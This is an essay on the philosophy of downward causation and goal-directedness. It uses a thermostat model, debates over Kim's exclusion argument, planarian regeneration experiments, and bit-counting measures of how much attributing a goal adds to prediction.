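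They give several reasons for denying that a whole and its parts can cause changes in each other. Most theories of causation require a cause and its effect to be distinct, and many require the cause to come first, but a whole overlaps with its parts and exists at the same time. Causation also usually runs one way, as when a virus produces spots on the skin but the spots do not produce the virus. In a mechanism, by contrast, a change in the whole is always a change in some of the parts, and a change in the parts can be a change in the whole.

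Craver and Bechtel explain how a whole can seem to act on its own parts. When a man called Hal starts to play tennis, his muscle cells use more glucose, apparently because of what Hal as a whole is doing. Nerve signals make his muscles contract, and contraction turns ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, into ADP. The extra ADP lets the reactions that break down glucose go ahead. The nerve signals are part of what playing tennis consists of, and they cause the changes in the cells in the ordinary way. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation and constitution a "mechanistically mediated effect".

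We can describe the thermostat similarly. Turning the dial raises *V*. With *k* unchanged, the rise in *V* constitutes the rise in the set point. The higher voltage makes the comparator close the relay, which starts the furnace. "The new set point started the furnace" is harmless shorthand for these steps.

This account removes the mystery from many top-down claims, but it doesn't answer Kim's exclusion argument, which is meant to show that higher-level causes do not exist. Craver and Bechtel say they assume that such causes do exist. They also admit that their arguments against causation between levels are not decisive. The argument from one-way causation seems the weakest when applied to a control loop, because causes that take time can run in both directions, as when a furnace warms a room and the warmer room then stops the furnace.

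### Intervening on the set point

The philosopher of science James Woodward agrees that a whole cannot act on its own parts. But in *Downward Causation and Levels*, he points out that wholes and parts are things, whereas causes are variables, which can take different values. A variable that describes a whole can affect a variable that describes one of its parts.

Nerve cells provide his main example. The voltage across a cell's membrane affects how easily ions pass through its channels, and the flow of ions changes the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley separated the two influences with a voltage clamp, which holds the membrane at a chosen voltage whatever the channels do. Because the clamp stopped the channels from affecting the voltage, Hodgkin and Huxley could measure how the voltage affected the channels. The channels are parts of the membrane, yet the voltage across the whole membrane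 changes how they behave.

Like Ellis, Woodward takes the interventionist view that *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* would reliably change *Y*. He also requires the two variables to be distinct, meaning that we could in principle set each to any of its values whatever the value of the other. Saying hello and saying hello loudly fail this requirement, because nobody can do the second without the first. The set point and the furnace pass it, because we can turn the dial to 22 in a cold room and still keep the furnace off by holding the relay open.

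These are the results of five arrangements of the thermostat:

| Change | *V* (millivolts) | *k* (millivolts per degree) | Set point | Furnace at 21 degrees | Furnace at 23 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 11 | 20 | Off | Off |
| Turn the dial up | 242 | 11 | 22 | On | Off |
| Fit a less sensitive sensor | 220 | 10 | 22 | On | Off |
| Fit that sensor and turn the dial down | 200 | 10 | 20 | Off | Off |
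| Jam the relay closed | 220 | 11 | 20 | On | On |

In a room at 21 degrees, raising the set point and jamming the relay have the same effect. At 23 degrees their effects differ, because the higher set point changes the temperature at which the furnace stops, whereas the jammed relay keeps it running however hot the room becomes. The effect of replacing the sensor depends on whether the set point changes. Replacing it starts the furnace if the set point rises as a result, but has no effect if we turn the dial down to compensate.

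This pattern is what Woodward's test of conditional independence looks for. Lower-level details are irrelevant to an effect, given a higher-level variable, if two conditions hold:

- Interventions on the details can change the effect, and so can interventions on the higher-level variable.
- Once an intervention has fixed the higher-level variable, further changes to the details that leave its value alone do not change the effect.

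In the standard example of a gas, vast numbers of different arrangements of molecules give the same temperature, and almost all of them produce the same pressure in a container of a given size. In the thermostat, 242 divided by 11 and 220 divided by 10 both give a set point of 22. The furnace behaves identically in both cases because, as the formula shows, *V* and *k* affect it only through their ratio.

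The result depends on which effect we want to explain. If we wanted to know how quickly the thermostat drains its battery, the two voltages might matter even after we knew the set point. The lower level also still matters when the result holds. Woodward notes that the equations for flowing fluids would fail if the forces that hold molecules together were different enough, even though we can use the equations without mentioning those forces.

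Conditional independence does not depend on our ignorance either. Woodward reports a point from the philosopher William Wimsatt about animals with limited senses. A person who runs from a tiger responds to features the eye can detect, and would still run if the tiger's molecules were arranged slightly differently. The comparator has a similar limit, because it responds only to which of two voltages is higher.

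### What an experimenter should hold fixed

A careful experimenter who changes one possible cause tries to hold the others constant. If the voltages are a rival cause of the furnace's starting, it seems we should hold them constant while we raise the set point. That is impossible, because the set point cannot change unless *V* or *k* does. Some philosophers conclude that interventionism supports Kim, since nobody can intervene on a higher-level variable by itself.

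Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what we should hold fixed. This seems right, because controlling for a rival cause makes sense when that cause could have stayed the same while the other changed. A set point can't change without a change in the circuit, just as a table's weight can't change without a change in the weight of its top or legs. We therefore can't infer anything about causes from our inability to change the set point while holding the circuit fixed.

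However, *Higher-Level, Downward and Specific Causation* reports an objection to this reply that Michael Baumgartner made in 2013. If every intervention on the set point also changes the voltages, no experiment can show that the set point contributed anything of its own. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses a similar idea to defend a view like Craver and Bechtel's. It describes interventions on a mechanism as "fat-handed", meaning they change more than one variable at once. Turning the dial changes the set point and a voltage together, so the furnace's response does not show that one acted on the other.

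Both objections are sound against the claim that the set point contributes something beyond what the circuit does. Woodward makes the weaker claim that, when the independence test succeeds, we lose nothing by naming the set point as the cause instead of listing voltages. He does not say that a lower-level explanation would be worse, or that the set point acts separately from the circuit.

A similar issue arises in statistical versions of the dispute. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses the philosopher Alexander Gebharter's argument that causal Bayesian networks, the probability diagrams on which interventionism relies, vindicate exclusion. In a working thermostat, screening off alone gives no reason to prefer the lower level, because the voltages and the set point screen each other off. Once we know *V*, *k* and the room temperature, learning the set point does not improve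 a prediction about the furnace, which is why the networks might seem to support exclusion. But if we know the set point and the room temperature instead, learning *V* and *k* does not improve the prediction either.

### A fault that makes the test fail

Suppose that the comparator wears out and reads every voltage above 225 millivolts as 225. With the dial turned up and the original sensor, the reference is 242 millivolts, and the sensor gives 231 when the room is at 21 degrees. The comparator reads both as 225, so it detects no difference and leaves the furnace off. With the less sensitive sensor, the reference is 220 and the sensor gives 210 at the same temperature, so the furnace runs. The furnace therefore behaves differently in the two arrangements, even though both have a set point of 22 degrees by our formula and the room is equally warm.

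The test has failed, and only the voltages now screen off the other description. We can no longer predict what the furnace will do from the fact that the set point is 22. With the original sensor, the faulty thermostat would hold the room near 20.5 degrees (225 divided by 11), and an engineer would have to look at the comparator to understand why.

We could rescue the test by redefining the set point as 20.5 in the first arrangement, much as Butterfield's macro-states can be made finer until they determine what follows. This is legitimate only if we can find the new set point without watching the furnace, for example by measuring the circuit and allowing for the 225-millivolt limit. If we always define the set point as whatever temperature the furnace switches at, then the set point controls the furnace by definition, and the two variables fail Woodward's requirement that we could set each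 independently.

*Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* argues that Woodward's conditions may raise the same difficulty for the many psychological states defined by their causal role, such as a belief defined partly by the behavior it produces. Goals are often defined this way too, for example as "whatever state makes the room settle at 22." A set point defined as a stored ratio of voltages avoids the problem.

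### Causes in proportion to their effects

Woodward only permits us to cite the set point. Stephen Yablo makes the stronger claim that the higher-level variable is sometimes a better candidate for the cause than its realizer. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at all red objects and nothing else sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Yablo says the target's redness is proportional to the effect, whereas its being crimson is too specific.

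List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into two conditions. A property *F* makes a difference to an effect *G* if:

- *G* occurs in every relevantly similar situation in which *F* is present.
- *G* does not occur in any relevantly similar situation in which *F* is absent.

Suppose a drug cures a disease at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. If a patient takes exactly 150 and recovers, the fact that the dose was at least 150 made the difference. Citing a dose of more than 50 would be too broad, because 100 would not have worked, and citing a dose of exactly 150 would be too narrow, because 200 would also have worked.

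When the room is at 21 degrees, "the reference is exactly 242 millivolts" is likewise too narrow to be the cause of the furnace starting, since 241 would have been enough. "The set point is exactly 22" is also too narrow, because 23 would have worked. The proportional cause is that the set point is above 21. If we are instead explaining why the room settles near 22 degrees, the exact set point is the right cause to cite. So proportionality favors the goal variable over the voltages, but how precisely to describe the goal depends on what we are explaining.

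List and Menzies use these conditions to reverse Kim's conclusion. They call a causal relation realization-insensitive if the effect would still occur after some small changes in how the higher-level cause is realized. When it is, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. For example, the set point, not the exact voltage, makes the difference to the furnace. If every small change in the realizer would prevent the effect, both can be causes. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, crimson would exclude redness as a cause of the pecking.

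The worn comparator produces this last kind of exclusion. Suppose the faulty thermostat has the less sensitive sensor and the furnace is running at 21 degrees. A set point above 21 does not guarantee that the furnace runs at that temperature, because the furnace stays off when the same set point comes from 242 and 11. Compared with the first four arrangements in the table, the particular combination of 220 and 10 makes the difference. Whether the goal or the circuit excludes the other therefore depends on the system, and philosophers cannot settle it by analyzing the word "cause".

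List and Menzies also apply their account to real neurons. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded the firing rates of neurons in monkeys' brains and used them to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. They were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many firing sequences produce the same average rate, so List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention, rather than the exact sequence, caused its reach. The experiment does not fully establish this, because some of the prediction errors could be due to details that the averages left out.

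Their account also depends on which situations count as similar. If the reference had not been 242 millivolts, it might have been 241, and the furnace would still have started. But it might equally have stayed at 220, where it was before anyone touched the dial, and the furnace would have remained off. With that comparison, the voltage made a difference. List and Menzies answer that scientists usually expect higher-level causal claims to hold however the cause is physically realized, so they should consider other realizers first. That is a good reason to count the set point as a cause, but not to deny that the voltage was one too, since the comparator responded to it.

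Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, develops a rival version of Yablo's theory and questions whether exclusion fails for causes that make a difference. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends an interventionist answer to Kim that differs in some respects from List and Menzies's.

Kim answered that making a difference is too weak a relation to count as causation. He had in mind production, in which a cause brings about its effect. For example, the comparator sends a current to the relay, but the set point sends no additional current. List and Menzies reply that Kim never explains what production is. If production means only that the cause is enough for the effect under many conditions, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not becoming pregnant.

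The pill example shows that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it, but someone could define production by a physical process, such as the transfer of energy. On that definition, the set point produces nothing beyond what the voltages produce. Kim and his critics could agree on every entry in the table of arrangements and still disagree about whether the set point is a cause, because they differ over which relation "cause" should name. Difference-making is the relation that matters to an experimenter who wants to know what would happen if somebody turned the dial.

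### Which of the three claims the replies support

The replies bear differently on the three claims that people make when they say that goals act from the top down:

| | Goal-level explanation | Goal-level causation | Irreducible downward causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craver and Bechtel | Supported, if a mechanism links the goal to its effects | Assumed between states of whole systems, but not from a whole to its parts | Not supported |
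| Woodward | Supported when the independence test succeeds | Supported when interventions on the goal have a uniform effect | Not supported |
| List and Menzies | Supported when the goal is proportional to the effect | Supported, sometimes to the exclusion of the realizer | Not supported |

The last column is the same throughout because every reply is consistent with the circuit being sufficient. The replies concern whether an effect can also have a higher-level cause when a lower-level cause is sufficient for it. If so, the set point can be a cause even though *V*, *k* and *T* already determine whether the furnace runs. Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, uses "downward causation" for this modest relation and describes it as similar to Ellis's account.

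### Whether a goal must make a detectable difference of its own

Some theorists think that a goal with only this modest role does not really do anything. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, argue that if physical processes fully realize a goal and suffice for the behavior, it makes no empirical difference whether the goal is present. They propose a Participation Criterion, which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish goal-directed behavior from behavior without a goal. They add that the difference must not rest on physiological factors that already have a sufficient explanation.

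The autogen is a hypothetical self-repairing particle in Deacon and García-Valdecasas's work. By this standard, it has no effective goal, because its chemistry explains everything it does. A thermostat would lack one for the same reason.

The first part of the criterion is easy to meet. Suppose a timer runs one furnace for twenty minutes of every hour, while a thermostat controls another. On an ordinary evening, both might keep a room near 22 degrees. If somebody opens a window in each room, only the thermostat's furnace runs longer. If somebody turns the thermostat's dial, only that room settles at a new temperature. Measurements can therefore distinguish a system with a set point from one without.

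Froese and colleagues would object that the difference lies in the wiring, which has a physical explanation. But no goal realized by a physical system could meet this second demand, because we would have to remove the goal and leave everything that realizes it in place. Woodward rejects the same experiment as impossible. Temperature would also fail this test, since nobody can remove a gas's temperature and leave its molecules moving as before, yet few people would conclude that temperature makes no difference to pressure.

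Froese and colleagues prefer to give up the assumption that physiology determines behavior. In their irruption theory, an organism's goals make its physiology less predictable, and they suggest measuring this as a rise in entropy. They propose that the organism amplifies these small fluctuations and that its organization turns them into suitable behavior. The theory is a version of irreducible downward causation, and they acknowledge that their account of how such effects appear and what they do in the body remains speculative.

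The predicted rise in entropy during purposeful behavior would be hard to use as evidence because it could have many causes. A loose wire, for example, makes a thermostat less predictable without giving it a goal. The theory also shares a problem with Ellis's appeal to molecular randomness, since chance alone does not favor any particular goal. If the organism's organization directs the fluctuations toward the goal, the theory faces another objection, because Froese and colleagues had argued that a goal contributes nothing when organization produces the effects attributed to it.

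They are right only about features of goals that no physical state realizes, such as a felt sense of purpose that could be absent while the body stayed exactly the same. If goals have such features, the three replies give no reason to think those features have any effects. The replies apply only to goals that consist of something in the system, as a set point does.

### Pressure, genes and neurons

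The exclusion argument applies to any higher-level state that supervenes on a lower-level state, is not identical to it, and has effects that the lower-level state is enough to cause. The higher-level state need not involve a goal. For example, the pressure of a gas moves a piston, but so do the collisions of its molecules. A gene affects the color of a flower, but the atoms in the cell are enough to produce the pigment. Neurons make a muscle contract, but so do the ions and molecules they consist of.

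Kim's argument also applies to the voltages that were supposed to exclude the set point. Many different arrangements of electrons give a reference of 242 millivolts, and the actual arrangement was enough to start the furnace, so by Kim's reasoning the voltage did nothing either. If physics has no lowest level, the causes at each level exclude those at the level above, and no causes remain at any level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers treat this result as a reductio ad absurdum, a proof that the argument is wrong because its consequences are absurd.

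Kim first tried to stop the argument from spreading by limiting it to properties of the same thing. Mental and neural properties compete, he argued, because both belong to a person or a brain. A table's weight does not compete with the weights of its parts, because the table and its parts are different things. A 10-kilogram table can make a scale read 10 kilograms, which neither its 6-kilogram top nor its 4-kilogram pedestal can do alone. Critics replied that the top and pedestal together are enough, since the table adds no weight beyond theirs and the scale does not read 20.

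He later relied on identity again, holding that the table's weight is identical to the combined weight of its parts, arranged as they are. This works well for a single table at one moment, but it is harder to apply to things that persist while their parts change. A bicycle with a new front tire is still the same bicycle, so it cannot be identical to the collection of parts it had yesterday. The difficulty is worse for organisms, which replace their parts constantly.

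Someone could accept the consequence and say that only fundamental physics, if there is such a thing, contains real causes. That position is consistent, but it gives no special reason to doubt goals, because it also implies that genes, neurons and voltages cause nothing. Anyone who keeps those causes must reject the exclusion principle or identify higher-level states with their realizers, and either step also allows a set point to be a cause. The remaining questions are empirical and concern particular systems, such as whether a given comparator still works above 225 millivolts.

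## What explanation by goals adds to prediction and experiment

An engineer could predict how warm a house will be tonight from the thermostat's circuit, but it is easier to predict it from the set point. Some biologists and philosophers think that goals in living things are more than a shortcut for prediction, and that research on mechanisms and natural selection leaves something out. A practical test of their claim is whether naming a goal helps anyone make a prediction or plan an experiment they would otherwise have missed.

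### The case against biological agency

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* in 2025 that the claim fails this test. They criticize the concept of "biological agency", a capacity for goal-directed activity and self-determination. Supporters of the concept attribute this capacity to all organisms, including those without nervous systems, and say that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain it.

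DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms tend toward some outcomes and away from others. They say that in organisms without complex nervous systems, this tendency is adaptation, and selection explains it. In their view, anyone who thinks goals are something more than adaptation should show that an organism's goals sometimes differ from what selection favored, and that knowing those goals leads to different predictions. They think persistence and plasticity are not enough to show that an outcome is a goal. Animals tend toward death from many starting points, and most living things stay close to the ground, but calling these outcomes goals adds nothing to our understanding of biology.

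Supporters of agency also point out that the same part can behave differently in different surroundings. A stem cell, for example, becomes one type of cell or another depending on signals from the tissue around it. They conclude that the whole system directs the part, and that a mechanism cannot explain this. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that biologists add the signals to their description of the mechanism. They also doubt that a goal explains much in such cases. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not help us predict when healing will go wrong and produce a tumor.

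The claim about self-determination is hard to test. To find out whether a whole yeast cell controls its parts, an experimenter would have to change the whole without changing any part. Experimenters can move, squeeze or destroy the cell, but these treatments have no specific effect on any one process. When biologists find a specific cause, it is usually a part. For example, one group of neurons largely controls a mammal's daily rhythms, even though they look like something the whole animal does. If "choosing" only means switching between stable ways of behaving, then *E. coli* chooses to digest lactose, but some chemical reactions and heated layers of fluid also make choices.

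I find no good answer to these points about self-determination in the biology of bacteria or yeast.

DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge about goals is easier to answer. The jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles are pursuing something other than what selection favored. DiFrisco and Gawne discuss similar cases, such as insects that lay eggs on car hoods, and reply that the behavior is goal-directed only because of past selection. Past selection explains how the behavior arose, but to predict what a beetle will do with a new object, a biologist needs to know which surfaces attract it. They would count this attraction as part of a feedback mechanism, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call the target of such a mechanism a goal.

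They also concede that thinking of something as an agent gives basic predictions, such as that it will avoid damage, but they say this is useful only when nothing is known about how the system works. Yet they acknowledge that biologists are far from fully understanding wound healing or how bodies get their shape. A correct guess about what a system is steering toward could still be useful when its mechanism is only partly understood.

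### What a system would have done otherwise

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, argues that goals support predictions about what a system would have done in other circumstances. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns left if the gazelle jumps left and right if the gazelle jumps right. Two conditional claims describe this pattern:

- If reaching the goal had required a different action, the animal would have taken that action.
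- If the animal had had a different goal, it would have acted differently.

The same pattern fits an amoeba hunting smaller prey, although the amoeba follows chemicals and engulfs its prey instead of running and biting. Fulda says experimenters can test such claims by changing either the circumstances or the goal while keeping the other the same.

Fulda applies this to a bacterium swimming toward glucose. A mechanical explanation describes how the cell produces its runs and tumbles. According to Fulda, it does not explain why the cell would have used another part of its repertoire if this pathway had failed. It also leaves the cell's arrival at the glucose as incidental, whereas in an explanation by goals the arrival is the reason the cell swims.

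*E. coli* fits this argument poorly. A cell that lacks the receptor for an attractant drifts, and a normal cell swims toward α-methylaspartate, which does not feed it. Predicting that the cell will do whatever is needed to get food gives the wrong answer in both cases, while predicting from the mechanism gives the right one. Mechanisms also support conditional claims. We can use the equations for receptor activity to predict what the cell would do if the attractant were at the other end of the dish.

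Fulda's comparison with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, is a better argument. Honey and milk consist of different molecules, but the same theory describes how both flow without mentioning those molecules. Similarly, "it is chasing prey" applies to both cheetahs and amoebas, which chase prey by very different mechanisms. This generality is an advantage, but viscosity is useful because an engineer can measure it in one experiment and use it to predict the result of another. Goals need to meet the same standard, so researchers should be able to infer a goal from some trials and predict what will happen in others, including trials in which the system fails.

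Fulda also asks how goals fit into the physical world. The organizational account explains this by identifying an organism's goal with maintaining itself. But an animal can survive failing to catch an insect it is pursuing, so a goal need not be a condition of the animal's existence. A rival ecological account describes goals by how an organism behaves in its surroundings, without describing the mechanism. Fulda proposes using both accounts, first identifying goals by behavior and then finding the organization that produces that behavior.

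### Literal goals and useful fictions

Whether citing a goal adds anything also depends on the kind of claim a biologist makes. Okasha distinguishes claims that an animal has a mental representation of a goal from claims that treat the animal as if it had one.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson devised two tests for literal goal-directedness. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unattractive to it. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit. Both hypotheses fit what the rat did during training but predict different behavior afterward, so attributing a goal leads to a new prediction. The second test is whether the rat adjusts when a different action starts to produce the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests, though Okasha thinks the second demands too much.

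The same kind of attribution can also mislead. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach prey, even when they lose sight of it, and they seem to study the route before setting out. But experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. A biologist who assumed the spiders were planning would look for the wrong mechanism.

Evolutionary biologists often use goals in the second way. They may say that a female rat kills malformed offspring because she does not want to waste resources on them, without making any claim about her thoughts. Okasha defends this habit because a list of separate functions would not show that most of an organism's traits contribute to a single overall goal. He calls this unity of purpose. It can fail, as when a parasite called the liver fluke makes infected ants climb to the tips of grass blades every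 evening, where sheep are likely to eat them and the fluke can complete its life cycle. A biologist who asked what the ant gains from the climb would find no answer, but that is a reason to look for a parasite.

DiFrisco and Gawne object to such language mainly when biologists do not make clear that it is a metaphor for selection, so they disagree with Okasha less than they appear to.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

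Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University studies planarian flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. The idea of a goal might guide experiments on this regrowth. Growth and remodeling stop when the worm reaches a particular shape, which Levin and his colleagues call the "target morphology". They suspected that the worm's tissues store this shape electrically.

To test this, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* worms (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). They soaked the trunks for two to three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighboring cells exchange electrical signals. Then they moved the trunks to plain water and examined them 21 days after the cut. Of nearly 600 trunks, 25% had grown a head at each end and 72%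 looked like normal worms. Most of the rest had no eyes and an irregular shape.

When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter grew two heads, whereas untreated fragments of this size grow only one. The researchers had at first assumed that the drug had not affected these worms. Durant and colleagues called them "cryptic" because nothing in their anatomy showed the change.

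They then cut worms of both types under several conditions:

| Worms | Treatment after the new cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptic | Water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Cryptic | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Cryptic | SCH-28080 | 1% of 100 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | All 100 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Solvent only | All 102 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% of 102 grew one head |

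The drug SCH-28080 blocks an ion pump and makes the inside of the worm's cells more negative. The two-headed worms that it returned to one head stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. The solvent alone served as a control, to show that it did not cause the change.

Neither a mutation nor leftover octanol is a likely explanation. The worms came from a single clonal strain, and octanol leaves their tissues within a day. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, which studied another flatworm species, reports that the drug does not alter genetic sequences. Durant and colleagues also found no difference between cryptic and normal worms in several markers of head and tail tissue or in the distribution of dividing stem cells. These samples were small, and other genes might differ.

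A voltage-sensitive dye did reveal a difference between normal worms and the cryptic worms that later grew two heads. In normal worms, cells near the head are less negative inside than cells near the tail. The cryptic worms had a second less negative region near the tail. The dye reached only the outermost layers of cells, so it could not show the voltage deeper in the body. The SCH-28080 results go beyond this correlation, because the researchers changed the voltage and the shape of the regrown worms changed too. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* supports the link, reporting that a treatment that makes cells less negative also produces two-headed worms and that SCH-28080 can produce worms with no head.

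### A stored target or a switch

Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) quotes Fallon Durant, the study's first author, describing the electrical gradients as "a kind of pattern memory". *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* extends this idea, proposing that many tissues outside the brain record past events in stable changes to their electrical circuits. On this reading, the voltage pattern sets the shape the worm regenerates, as a thermostat's dial sets a room's temperature. Octanol would then have changed the setting, and the worm's repair system worked normally toward a different shape.

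On the bottom-up reading, the worm contains a circuit with two stable states, like a light switch. Durant and colleagues also describe it this way, and they offer a model of how it could work in which nothing represents the worm's shape. In a normal worm, a signal passes from front to rear and ensures that a rear wound grows a tail. Octanol blocks the signal, so the processes that build heads and tails compete at the rear wound, and the outcome is random. If a tail grows, its voltage is still abnormal, which keeps the signal from restarting, so the competition recurs at the next cut.

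Other work identifies parts of the mechanism. *An insight into planarian regeneration* reports that silencing a single gene, *β-catenin-1*, makes flatworms grow a head at any wound. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model that explains the results of many treatments. By testing its new predictions, they found that the nervous system helps determine which end becomes the head. Two-headed worms also occur without treatment, though rarely. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* cites a report of four in a single culture of another species.

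The two readings are compatible up to a point, because a circuit with two stable states can store one of two targets. They differ over how much the voltage pattern specifies. If it specifies the shape of the whole body, as a dial can set any temperature in its range, new patterns should produce new shapes. If it only selects between a head and a tail at each wound, regeneration should have only a few possible outcomes.

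An experimenter could try to distinguish a stored shape from a local switch by giving a patch on a worm's side the voltage of a head until a third head grew there. The experimenter would then cut the worm in several places, in plain water, sometimes removing the whole patch. If the worm regrew all three heads after every cut, it would be returning to a stored shape by different routes. If the third head came back only when part of the patch remained at the wound, a local switch would be the better explanation.

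The cryptic worms are already evidence against the simplest version of the stored target. A system with a target should reach the same state from many starting points, but these worms end up with one head or two by chance, and neighboring pieces of one fragment can turn out differently. If a quarter of the cryptic worms become two-headed at each cut and none change back, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, will still have one head after five cuts. The share of two-headed worms rises with each cut, although no cryptic worm is steering toward two heads. In Durant and colleagues' model, these worms have lost a memory rather than acquired a new one.

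The idea of a target was still useful in the laboratory. If the shape a worm will regrow can differ from its current shape, it makes sense to cut a normal-looking worm again and try to reset a two-headed one. Someone who thought only about circuits could have thought of the same experiments, and every treatment acted on channels or pumps. The experiments therefore support using targets to plan research, but they do not show that the worm determines its own shape in a way that an account of its mechanisms would leave out.

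### The intentional stance and the observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made usefulness the test of whether something has goals. In his terms, we take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and predict its behavior from its beliefs and desires. Dennett saw no sharp line between systems that really have beliefs and desires and those we can usefully treat as having them.

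*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three examples. Physics is the easier way to predict a falling stone, because saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting". The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short and lets us predict a great deal.

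The best stance therefore depends partly on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of description, as Orseau and colleagues note. Someone with unlimited computing power might never need to mention goals.

The physicist Inés Samengo has argued that goals depend on an observer. A goal-directed system brings many different starting states to the same end state. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different complete states of the world can never become the same one. Different states can seem to merge only if an observer follows some variables and ignores others. Suppose one house starts the day cold and another starts it hot, and both are at 20 degrees by evening. The difference between them still exists in the fuel one burned and the heat the other released outdoors. An observer who follows only the room temperature misses that difference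 and sees both houses reach the same goal.

Choosing which variable to follow does not make goals arbitrary. Once we choose room temperature, anyone can check whether it returns to 20 degrees after a disturbance. We also choose a variable when we say that hot coffee cools to the temperature of the room whatever its starting temperature, and the cooling still happens outside our minds.

### Counting the bits that a goal saves

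If goals help us predict, we should be able to measure how much. Suppose a biologist puts a cell in a channel eight times, tossing a coin each time to decide which end gets a source of aspartate. The cell reaches the end with the aspartate every time. We can compare two hypotheses by the number of bits needed to encode these results under each. An event with probability *p* under a hypothesis takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so less probable events take more bits.

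If the cell wanders at random, each arrival has a probability of one half and takes 1 bit to encode. If the cell seeks aspartate and succeeds 95% of the time, each arrival takes 0.074 bits. But the biologist could have proposed other goals. If 16 substances were equally plausible, naming one would take log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

| | Wanders at random | Seeks aspartate |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the goal | 0 bits | 4 bits |
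| Eight arrivals | 8 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Total | 8 bits | 4.6 bits |

The goal saves about 3.4 bits. After four arrivals it would have saved nothing, because naming the goal would still have taken more bits than it saved in describing the arrivals. The goal hypothesis gives a miss a probability of only 5%, so describing a miss takes 4.3 bits. With seven arrivals and one miss, the total under the goal hypothesis would be 8.8 bits, and random wandering would be the better hypothesis.

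Orseau and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a probability that a system is an agent. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues fairly well. If both possibilities start out equally likely,

P(agent | behavior) = *A*/(*A* + *D*),

where *A* and *D* are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses give to the observed behavior. A saving of 3.4 bits makes the behavior about 11 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, which gives a probability of about 91%.

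In the channel, however, the rival hypothesis was only random wandering. Orseau and colleagues test a stronger rival in simulations where a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. Their rival hypothesis is that the triangle is a device that chooses each move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules. Specifying one rule takes 48 bits, while specifying one of the four balloons as a goal takes 2. A short path involves only a few of the situations, so the device's real disadvantage is smaller than this difference. Some paths, such as following a wall, still fit a device better than a goal. The method also allows an agent to change its goal, but only rarely.

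Being more efficient than random wandering shows that behavior is organized around some outcome, but not that a goal predicts the behavior better than a mechanism does. For *E. coli*, the rule "tumble less when the attractant is increasing" would predict the eight arrivals about as well as the goal does.

### A score for one mouse

Lee and McShea's measures need recorded paths toward a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a more general score that applies to any decision, including those of AI systems. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

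They first ask how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave. To avoid assuming that it is perfect, they consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random behavior that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. Then they choose whichever of these behaviors best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better it does than a random guess:

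score = average of [log₂ *q* − log₂(1/*n*)],

where *q* is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the mouse took, and *n* is the number of possible actions. Here the best prediction is 80% toward the cheese, so the score is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28 bits per decision.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the mouse cannot affect, such as tomorrow's sunrise. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could give such a mouse a negative score.

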